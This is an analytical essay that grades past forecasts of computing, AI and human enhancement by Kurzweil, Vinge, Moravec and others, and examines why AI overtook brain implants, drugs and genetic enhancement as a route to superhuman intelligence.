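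In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn used eight open-ended AI research tasks to test skill at deciding which experiments are worth running. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Research has looked like a safer place for human judgement because it depends on this skill.

In ordinary work, AI still helps people do more. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, though people are poor judges of time saved. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, some of the saved hours will not lead to more discoveries.

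### Grades for the computing forecasts

| Forecast | Due date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware matches the brain's speed (Moravec) | 2002 to 2032 | True |
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second (Kurzweil) | 2009 | True |
| A supercomputer reaches 20 petaflops (Kurzweil) | 2009 | False |
| A $1,000 device matches the human brain's speed (Kurzweil) | 2019 | False |
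| Optical fibre carries ten times as much (British Telecom) | 2016 | True |
| Analysing brains may be faster than inventing AI from scratch (Merkle) | None given | False |
| The internet as a combined tool of people and machines (Vinge) | None given | True |
| Computers and networks away from a desk (Vinge) | None given | True |
| Art that joins human taste to computer images (Vinge) | None given | True |
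| Decision aids that the user guides (Vinge) | None given | True |
| Groupware that makes a team better than its members (Vinge) | None given | Weakly true |
| Human intuition applied to machine problems (Vinge) | None given | Weakly true |
| Chess teams that outplay programs (Vinge) | None given | Weakly true |
| Greater-than-human intelligence by any route (Vinge) | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet due |

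The chess and intuition forecasts are only weakly true because the human contribution faded once the programs improved.

The period Vinge gave for his forecast has not ended, although some people would say that AI has already fulfilled it. A program that settles questions the best mathematicians had failed to answer is certainly better than people at something important, but Vinge meant minds that drive progress in general. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. The AI of 2026 fits neither description neatly, because it is far beyond people in some areas and unreliable in others.

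The transition to superhuman intelligence may be what Vinge (2005) described as a "soft takeoff", lasting years, with a beginning and end that people might dispute. He also listed signs that no such transition was coming: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind supply, and software would be too weak to support radical hardware research. Large software projects still fail, but demand for hardware is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024.

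Informed people disagree about what will happen in the remaining four years. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Patel later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that a rapid burst of self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If Patel is right, Vinge's forecast will come true just in time. Erdil's dates make it more likely that the forecast will fail, but full automation is a stricter test than Vinge's, since a machine could be more intelligent than any person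 before it could do every job.

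## How earlier reviewers scored the same forecasts

Kurzweil's 1999 book makes hundreds of dated forecasts, only a few of which have been graded so far in this report. Other reviewers have graded large numbers of them, and the share they found correct ranges from 7 to 94 per cent. The reviewers did not all score the same list, but much of the spread comes from how they divided the text into separate forecasts and how they interpreted words such as "common".

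### Kurzweil's own scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 forecasts for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, calculated in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that these two groups together made up 94.4 per cent of the forecasts.

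By October, Kurzweil was counting 147 forecasts in the same book. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, which put his score at 86 per cent.

Kurzweil had no category for forecasts too vague to grade, and he usually read vague wording in his own favour. He had predicted that computer-controlled braces would let paralysed people walk and climb stairs. He marked this correct, although his first example, the iBot, is a wheelchair. He had also predicted that people would create most text by dictation. He admitted that they did not, but marked the forecast "partially correct" because good dictation apps had just come out.

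Kurzweil had an argument for being lenient about dates. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, by holding a written conversation that judges could not tell from a person's. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil would say that his picture of the future was right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

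That is reasonable if the question is who understood the general direction of technology. It is less convincing from someone who says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie objected on similar grounds, pointing out that a company that relied on Kurzweil's dates could have launched its products years too early.

### The volunteers' scores

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out only his failures. Stuart Armstrong, lead author of the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, avoided this by drawing ten paragraphs at random from Kurzweil's chapter on 2009. He recalls in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that he judged five to be true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. A reader who graded the same paragraphs, and passed only those in which every part was true, put the score at 10 to 20 per cent but thought that grading sentence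 by sentence would have raised it.

Armstrong then recruited volunteers to assess all 172 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* reports that 18 people offered to help and nine did, making 531 judgements between them. Armstrong told them to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark down obvious ones. Of the statements they assessed, they rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false.

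A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher, placing 30 per cent of the statements on the true side and 57 per cent on the false side. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, but together they graded all except one, so their choices explain little of the difference. They also had no instruction to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. A false sentence may therefore have lowered the grade of a true one beside it, or the volunteers may simply have been stricter.

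In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 judgements. About half of these were "false", the lowest grade, and only about 24 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". The drop is harder to interpret because the rules had changed. The first volunteers had accepted anything that came true by 2011, but *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told the new ones to judge 2019 alone and to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Ignoring the pandemic mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most lessons and meetings would take place remotely, and for a while in 2020 they did. The exclusion was fair, since he had expected people to prefer remote meetings, not to be forced into them.

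The 34 assessors agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false. These included Kurzweil's predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available and popular for medical examinations and sex.

These five failures are closely connected. For example, if nobody can buy convincing equipment for artificial touch, doctors cannot be using it either. Splitting the passage into separate forecasts turns what could be counted as one error into several. Splitting can inflate the number of successes in the same way, so 105 statements provide much less evidence than 105 unrelated forecasts would.

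### Two verdicts on three-dimensional chips

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" and that a transition from single-layer chips was under way. He later marked this correct, while Rennie called it simply wrong. They largely agreed about the market, however. Kurzweil cited a projection that chips stacked with a newer kind of vertical connection would make up 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie cited a projection that three-dimensional devices would by then make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and about 6 per cent of the rest.

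Kurzweil and Rennie differed over what "commonly used" means. In his January reply, Kurzweil wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. By October he claimed this only for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices such as motion sensors. He was right if a technology is common once it is standard in one kind of product. Rennie took "common" to refer to chips in general, and considered three-dimensional chips a niche product with a few uses in memory and cameras. His reading is closer to what the book's readers would have understood in 1999, because the forecast describes the circuitry of computers. "Weakly false" seems the fairest grade, since the transition had begun.

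A grade can also depend on which passage of the book the reviewer uses. The timeline's forecast that bioengineered treatments would *greatly* reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009 is graded "weakly false" above. In his own review, Kurzweil quotes a milder sentence from the main chapter, that such treatments "have reduced the toll". That version deserves at least "weakly true", because some bioengineered drugs did save lives. Rennie noticed a third version in a chapter where Kurzweil talks with an imaginary woman from the future. She tells him that the new drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that.

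### The lowest score

Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the 86 per cent figure in 2022 after finding that admirers were still repeating it. He graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one admirer had cited as evidence, and found 7 per cent of them accurate. His score is not directly comparable with the others, because the list includes predictions from several books and summarises them in other people's words. Luu was also the only judge.

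Luu graded other futurists too, and most did no better. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions preposterous, scored 3 per cent on the first part of his 1997 book, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent. Luu also graded some people remembered for good forecasts, but acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

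In the table, "right" includes Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true". Forecasts that the judges called partly correct or could not decide on are in neither column.

| Judges | Forecasts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
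| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

The score from Armstrong's nine volunteers is probably the most reliable one for Kurzweil's 2009 forecasts, because several people followed published rules and graded the statements in random order. They may have missed some obscure products that Kurzweil knew about. A commenter suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's explanations to see how much their grades would change, which would be a good test.

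### Whether Kurzweil did better on software

In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that Kurzweil tended to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change, but predicted software much better. For example, he had expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. Speech transcription and translation apps, by contrast, had become good enough for everyday use in the previous few years, and the commenter thought few people in 1999 would have predicted this from the methods of the time.

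Kurzweil's review of his forecasts for 2009 shows no such pattern. He marked 19 of his 26 computing forecasts entirely correct, and seven of the first nine on health. But most of those nine are about information technology, such as digital patient records and software that interprets medical images, so they barely test his ability to forecast biology.

Kurzweil's forecasts for life span are a better test. Future and Cosmos quotes his prediction that expected life span would exceed 100 years by 2019, when the latest US figure was 78.9. Luu traced this kind of error to the figure Kurzweil started from. In 2001 Kurzweil again forecast that life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year, this time by 2011. He said it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but the actual US figure was about 0.2 years. By 2016 he had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

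The grades in the earlier sections allow a rough comparison that includes the other forecasters. The table leaves out forecasts that are not yet due or cannot be decided, and Merkle's comparison of brain research and AI.

| Field | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Software, networks and new ways of using computers | 7 | 0 |
| Computer chips, memory and optical fibre | 4 | 2 |
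| Brain implants | 2 | 1 |
| Brain mapping and scanning | 0 | 4 |
| Medicine and life span | 0 | 2 |

Brain scanning and biology did worst. Software's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because all seven forecasts are Vinge's and none had a date, so none could be marked wrong for coming true late. Both hardware failures are Kurzweil's, which fits the commenter's view of him but doesn't show that hardware is generally hard to forecast. Moravec and British Telecom did well with more cautious figures.

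The evidence on Kurzweil's own software forecasts is the commenter's impression and a few individual cases. Those cases suggest that he was often right about what software would do but wrong about when. He expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, but the first popular apps came out only in the last months of that year. The forecast was false in 2009, though a decade later it fairly described an ordinary phone. Life expectancy, by contrast, was still more than 20 years short of his figure at that point.

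### Forecasts from 1967 and from the 2020s

An older set of forecasts shows a similar difference between fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. Kahn and Wiener apparently expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true, so they were badly overconfident.

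The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, and the other two were about missile defence and peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. Albright's 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. This supports the contrast between computing and biology, but not the one between software and hardware, because the computing category includes both.

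Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to say how much foresight a score of 45 per cent required. The volunteers' scores for Kurzweil have the same problem.

Some recent forecasters of AI have made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be too slow. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the best model reached 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it about 9 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached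 the gold-medal standard. These forecasts looked only one to three years ahead, though, whereas Kurzweil's dates were least accurate over twenty years.

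## Why the AI route pulled ahead

By December 2026 AI had settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for more than a century, but no implant, drug or edited gene had raised a healthy person's abilities above the normal human range. In 1993 Vinge had thought it very likely that improving people would be the easier route. His argument was sensible enough to be worth examining for the step that failed.

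### Vinge's argument, step by step

The argument takes up only a few sentences of Vinge's paper. Written out in full, it has four parts:

1. People already contain a working solution to the hardest problems of intelligence.
2. Engineers who build a machine mind must first find out what a human mind is, and then construct all of it.
3. Engineers who improve a person can add to the working solution without finding out how it works.
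4. Amplification should therefore reach greater-than-human intelligence with less effort than AI.

Vinge's argument also depends on a third part, which he never stated, that adding to a mind takes less understanding than building one. Otherwise, starting from a person would save little.

The first part was true, but it ended up helping AI, because language models learn from what people have written, which can be collected without brain surgery. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words.

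The second part was wrong. The engineers who trained these models had no theory of common sense and did not need one, because training adjusts a network's weights until its answers improve. Neuroscience did supply some ideas. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that the retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that each type repeats the same circuit across the whole field of view. The networks that succeeded with images in 2012 also save effort by repeating the same computations across the image. But borrowing this one idea from the eye falls far short of what Vinge called "figuring out what we really are".

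Vinge had imagined something very like deep learning. He suggested that the first superhuman machine might surprise even its makers, who would protest that "all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". These makers would have built a mind without first working out what a mind is. If Vinge found this plausible, he should not have assumed that AI would have to wait for a full understanding of people.

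The third part failed for implants. Vinge himself wrote that a fast link through the optic nerve would require detailed knowledge of the visual system. Speech implants are a partial exception, because their decoders learn to turn brain signals into words without any theory of how the brain produces speech. But researchers train those decoders on sentences they already know, and they have no comparable record of a memory or a half-formed idea.

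Sending information into the brain is harder still. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Why Brain-to-Brain Communication Is No Longer Unthinkable*, computing power and programming are adequate for linking two brains, but the interface is the obstacle, especially from computer to brain. To add an ability, an implant has to deliver a signal the brain can use, and for most abilities nobody knows what that signal would be.

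Part three does hold for software. A search engine makes people more capable without anyone understanding their brains, and such software arrived early, as Vinge expected. But a program that helps with a task can be improved until it does the task alone, as happened in chess. Much of the work on software amplification therefore also advanced the AI route.

### Who expected AI to come first

Vinge's paper quotes a 1960s forecast by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The date was wrong, though the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 may be an early form of the process he described. Good's argument gives no reason to expect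 AI before amplification, because enhanced people might be better at enhancing people.

Moravec had better reasons. He expected hardware to reach the brain's speed within decades and programs to learn most of their content from examples. Both happened without anyone having to map the brain.

In 1998 Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea examined more critically. He invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and the debate then moved to the Extropians mailing list for two weeks. One post there, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, is apparently by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then developing the idea of a "seed AI" that improves its own code. The post treats it as an open question whether AI or neurological enhancement would produce superhuman intelligence first, and concedes that its detailed account would be "totally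 irrelevant" if enhancement did.

In his reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge reduced his claim to two points and did not specify a route to superhuman intelligence. He argued that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances.

According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, Hanson argued that the easy ways of raising human intelligence would soon run out. The small effects of modafinil and methylphenidate fit that view well. But in a 1994 essay on uploading, he had also argued that copying a brain might come before AI, because a copyist needs to understand only how small parts behave, not how the whole mind works.

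Hanson was right that a way to build intelligent machines without first understanding intelligence would be valuable. Deep learning provided one that didn't require uploading, and its training data was text and photographs, which are far easier to collect than the wiring of a brain. Uploading also requires knowing which details of the brain to copy, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a central unresolved question.

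### How fast each technology grew

Electronics improved much faster than the tools for recording from brains. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording analyzed 56 studies from about five decades. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports their finding that the largest number of neurons recorded at once doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. At that rate, the number would grow about 13-fold in the 27 years from 1999 to 2026. Computing power that doubles every two years would grow about 12,000-fold in the same time.

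Newer estimates suggest faster progress in brain recording. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, notes that Stevenson had since lowered the estimated doubling time to six years. The post's own fit, which gave more weight to recent, larger recordings, produced an estimate of 4.5 years. A model in which progress speeds up gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

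| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth over 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years | 13-fold |
| The same, Stevenson's update | 6 years | 23-fold |
| The same, xcorr's steady-growth model | 4.5 years | 64-fold |
| The same, xcorr's current rate | 3.6 years | 180-fold |
| Computing power per dollar, Epoch AI's estimate for GPUs | 2.5 years | 1,800-fold |
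| Computing power, conventional rule | 2 years | 12,000-fold |

The 180-fold figure is too high for the whole period because it applies the latest rate to years when growth was slower. Even so, it is only a tenth of the lower figure for computing.

Optical imaging is the exception. It makes active neurons glow so that a microscope can record them, and xcorr estimated that the number recorded this way doubles in a little under two years. Zanichelli and colleagues, who also account for how often each neuron is measured, find that recording capacity across all methods has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years, a rate similar to that of GPUs. But these experiments are on mice and fish, and light scatters too much in tissue to reach deep into a human brain.

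Implants for people have followed the slower trend. BrainGate's device had 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. The neuroscientist Sumner Norman wrote in an online comment that devices likely to be usable in people within five years have hundreds or thousands of electrodes, tens of thousands at best, and that one neuron per electrode is a fair assumption. Going from 10,000 neurons, a generous starting point, to every neuron in a human brain would take about 23 doublings. That is 170 years at the 2011 rate and more than 80 at xcorr's fastest rate.

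The gap in growth rates matters because progress in both fields depends on repeated doubling. Musacchio explains that Stevenson and Kording tried to predict when a neuron would fire from the activity of its neighbours. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so going from 100 to 200 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They expected the gains to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's inputs. Language models also improve by a fairly steady amount each time their computing power doubles. A field that gets 13 doublings in 27 years will therefore improve much more than one that gets four.

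Growth rates still can't fully explain why the AI route pulled ahead, because cheap computing helped the brain technologies too. Implant output rose about 90-fold, from Johnny Ray's three letters a minute to T15's 56 words a minute, because decoders improved as well as electrodes.

Biology also had a fast-improving technology in DNA sequencing. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology might advance even faster than computer speeds, and sequencing did. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and under $1,000 two decades later, a 100,000-fold fall, while computing that doubled every two years would have improved about 1,000-fold. Yet cheap sequencing has so far produced embryo selection with an expected gain of a few IQ points, because the cost of reading DNA was not what was holding human enhancement back.

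### How soon researchers can try again

The 2012 image network took five or six days to train. A student with the same two graphics cards could change the design and retrain it about 60 times a year. A failed run wasted some electricity but injured no one.

A new implant needs animal tests, a regulator's permission, volunteers who understand the risks, and surgery. Researchers then have to wait, because an electrode that works in the first month may fail in the third year. Columbia Engineering's undated article *Brains and machines* counted 13 people who had received BrainGate's implant since 2004. The worldwide total of 80 people by December 2024 is about three a year since Johnny Ray's operation.

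Quick trials can make up for a lack of theory. In September 2026 *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* described research on these devices as "method-heavy, theory-light" and said that nobody has established when a person's intention can be read reliably from noisy signals. Deep learning has much the same problem, and its engineers often cannot say why a change works, but they can test the next one within days.

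AI researchers also had common benchmarks. Every team in the 2012 image contest classified the same photographs and was scored the same way. Of the 112 implant studies that Dohle and colleagues reviewed, 18 reported how fast the user could communicate and nine reported an information rate. It is hard to tell which implant design is better when most studies don't measure the same thing.

An implant's software can improve quickly, however, because a better language model reduces errors without new surgery. Slow human trials also explain little about the pace of brain mapping, which uses dead animals. Biologists still took 37 years to get from a map of a worm's nervous system to one of a fly larva's brain.

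Drugs fit this explanation even less well. Researchers could test approved stimulants on healthy volunteers in an afternoon, but dozens of trials found only small benefits, and more trials would only have measured those benefits more precisely.

Regulation alone probably explains less than its critics suppose, because the rules were not holding back an enhancement that worked. Regulation has delayed implants, and bans in many countries have kept edited embryos almost entirely out of clinics. But Kennedy went to Belize for his implant to avoid the American rules, and it gave him no useful new ability. Editing ten common variants would add perhaps three IQ points, even where it was legal.

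### Ten bits per second

An implant for a healthy person has to work better than hands, a voice and a phone. How much better it can be depends on how fast people can communicate by any means.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this measures how many yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which gives 10 bits per second using Shannon's estimate of one bit per character of English text. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count because they don't change the text.

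To check whether the typist's fingers were the limit, Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it in just over seven. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and doing that in 5.5 seconds is a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. Studying the cube took nearly as long as turning it, but it should have taken far less time if slow hands were the limit.

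| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Expert typing in English | 10 |
| Professional play of the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Following spoken English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

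The rates vary fairly widely, and the speech figures depend on how much of a language's predictability the analyst allows for. But all of them are tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-detecting cone cells in one eye have a capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second, about 100 million times the rate at which a person acts on what they see.

Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink is to fix a "bandwidth problem" between people and computers. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", a paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and that a telephone would do as well. The paper calls the feeling of having far more to say than the mouth can deliver the "Musk illusion".

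Results from implants are consistent with this so far. T15's silent tests come to 4 bits per second at five bits a word, the figure Zheng and Meister use for typing. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second moving a cursor with his implant, while Neuralink's own engineers reached about 10 on the same test with a mouse. Devices that need no surgery do much worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse and less than 0.5 for a brain interface worn on the head.

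Vinge's million-bit link through the optic nerve looks no better as an upgrade for a healthy person. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve's million fibres can together carry up to 100 million bits per second. The link would have added one per cent to that, and people already ignore most of what the nerve carries.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has a commercial interest, replied to the estimate in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He accepts that people act on fewer than about 50 bits per second but argues that reading those few bits takes a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. This is a good reason to build implants with many electrodes, but it doesn't imply that users will communicate faster than a healthy person can by talking.

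Angle also argues that experience is much richer than decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw expresses one bit, but the fun is in seeing the picture, aiming and feeling the ball leave the hand. A blind or paralysed person may reasonably want all of that back. This supports restoring lost abilities, but gives no reason to think an implant would make a healthy person more intelligent.

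Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip (Zimmer, 2024). Including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter more here because the forecasts were about thinking.

Jiang (2026) replies more cautiously in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, pointing out that all the measurements were made on people using their natural bodies. Whether there is a faster inner stream of plans or meanings is still an open question. Jiang expects extra electrodes to bring real but shrinking gains. They reduce errors and guesswork, but the person still has to form an intention and confirm that the decoded words are what they meant, because a word can become active in the brain's language system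 without being one the person wants to say.

Jiang also gives a reason to doubt that the inner stream is much faster. Mammal brains differ in volume several-thousandfold, but their electrical rhythms run at similar speeds. One proposed explanation is that these rhythms match the speed of the muscles the brain controls, whose proteins are much the same in all mammals. If that is right, a brain with a faster outlet would still work at the same speed. The evidence is only suggestive, since nobody has tested the idea by giving a brain a faster outlet.

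Skills raise a similar problem for devices that write information into the brain. Jiang points out that a pianist's brain activity is fitted to that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing. Copying that activity into another person's brain would send commands meant for a different body. Stimulation might speed up practice but couldn't easily replace it.

The estimated speed limit weakens the case for a faster connection between people and computers, but it has little bearing on drugs, genetic changes or devices that improve memory or reasoning from within. A proof that took a mathematician ten years may fit on thirty pages, and someone who communicated at 10 bits per second but had much better ideas would still count as superhumanly intelligent. Drugs, genetic changes and internal devices fell short because nobody found a method with a large effect.

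### Copies and patients

GPT-3's 175 billion weights fit in about 350 gigabytes, which a fast data-centre connection can transfer in five minutes. The copy works as well as the original. If developers fix a fault in the model, they can send the correction to every user the same day.

Each brain implant requires surgery, and the electrodes end up beside different neurons in each patient, so a decoder trained on one person does not work properly on the next. Embryo selection is even slower, since each use produces at most one child.

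Being able to copy software also made AI research more valuable to investors. An AI company can spread the cost of one expensive training run over millions of customers, while an implant company has to pay for another operation each time it gains a user.

Some brain technologies can also be copied cheaply. A factory can make pills by the million, and surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which shows that surgery can reach many people once a device works well. But a single superhumanly intelligent person would have fulfilled Vinge's forecast. Easy copying therefore explains how AI spread and paid for itself much better than it explains why AI pulled ahead in the first place.

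### Whether money made the difference

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend up to $740 billion that year. Some of this money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but data centres account for much of the growth.

Brain research gets far less money. The BRAIN Initiative, the main US government programme for developing tools to study the brain, had about $320 million in 2025, less than half its budget two years earlier. Investors have put 9.37 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into China's brain-interface companies since 2013. The four American companies spent that much roughly every 28 hours, on average, in 2025.

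The order of events suggests that money does not fully explain the AI route's lead, even though these sums are so unequal. The network that won the 2012 image contest ran on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. When deep learning began to succeed, the best-funded single attempt to imitate a brain was a brain-simulation project, the Human Brain Project, which the European Union backed in 2013 with funding that was to reach about €1 billion.

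AI's early successes attracted money, which greatly enlarged its lead. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 600,000 times as many operations as training the 2012 network. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would account for a 16-fold increase. Companies got most of the rest by buying many more chips, running them for longer and choosing designs better suited to neural networks. They could use the scaling research of 2020 to estimate what they would get for the money, whereas nobody could tell a funder how much more intelligent a person would become for each extra billion dollars spent on implants.

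AI researchers could start cheaply in 2012 because people who played video games had already paid for decades of work on graphics chips, which were sold in shops. Some brain recording has benefited in the same way. The post on xcorr attributes the fast progress of optical imaging to the markets for phone cameras and telecommunications, which made good light sensors inexpensive. There was no mass market for electrodes that survive for decades in a human brain, so implant researchers had to develop those themselves.

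Nobody can know what brain research would have achieved with AI's budget. Schons's estimate of $100 billion for a first human connectome equals about three months of the four companies' 2025 spending, so cost alone no longer prevents such a map. But the estimate depends on tracing software that did not exist in the 1990s, and the Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated brain despite its large budget. More money would probably have brought better electrodes and earlier maps. Whether it would have produced a smarter person is less clear, because nobody had a design to fund.

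### Whether AI could revive amplification

AI is already improving the technologies it overtook. Neural networks decode attempted speech, and programs such as PATHFINDER have removed much of the labour of tracing neurons. If AI keeps getting better at research, it might also find drugs, electrode materials or genetic variants that people have missed. On this view, amplification stalled only because the tools weren't good enough.

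AI speeds up thinking and analysis more than physical work. Wellcome's estimate for imaging a mouse brain is $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading might cost another $90 million to $260 million after an 80-fold saving. Software that made no mistakes would eliminate the proofreading and cut the combined bill by between a quarter and just over half, but technicians would still have to stain, cut and photograph every slice.

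Implants have the same problem with time. A computer might produce a better design in a day, but showing that it lasts ten years in a person takes ten years. AI could still help a good deal by predicting which designs will fail, so that surgeons test fewer of them. With genetic enhancement, researchers have to wait for the children to grow up, however good the method of choosing embryos becomes.

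Better AI also makes an implant less useful to a healthy user. Zheng and Meister describe a paralysed person who gets a drink by saying three words to a robot, which works out the rest. As machines do more with a short request, people gain less from a faster way of making requests, and a microphone is enough for most purposes.

Musk argues the opposite, that people will need a faster link to keep up with AI. But Zheng and Meister expect machines to work at thousands of bits per second in places now designed for people, such as roads, and advise humans to stay out of the way, as snails should avoid highways. A modest improvement, such as an implant that doubled a person's rate to 20 bits per second, would barely narrow that gap.

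A medical revival is more plausible. AI may well give many more paralysed people fluent speech and eventually give some blind people useful sight, and it could make a complete mouse connectome affordable. If it also led to a real enhancement for healthy people in the 2030s or later, Vinge would have been right that progress on each route helps the other. But he would still have been wrong about which route was easier, because enhancement would have needed AI to come first.
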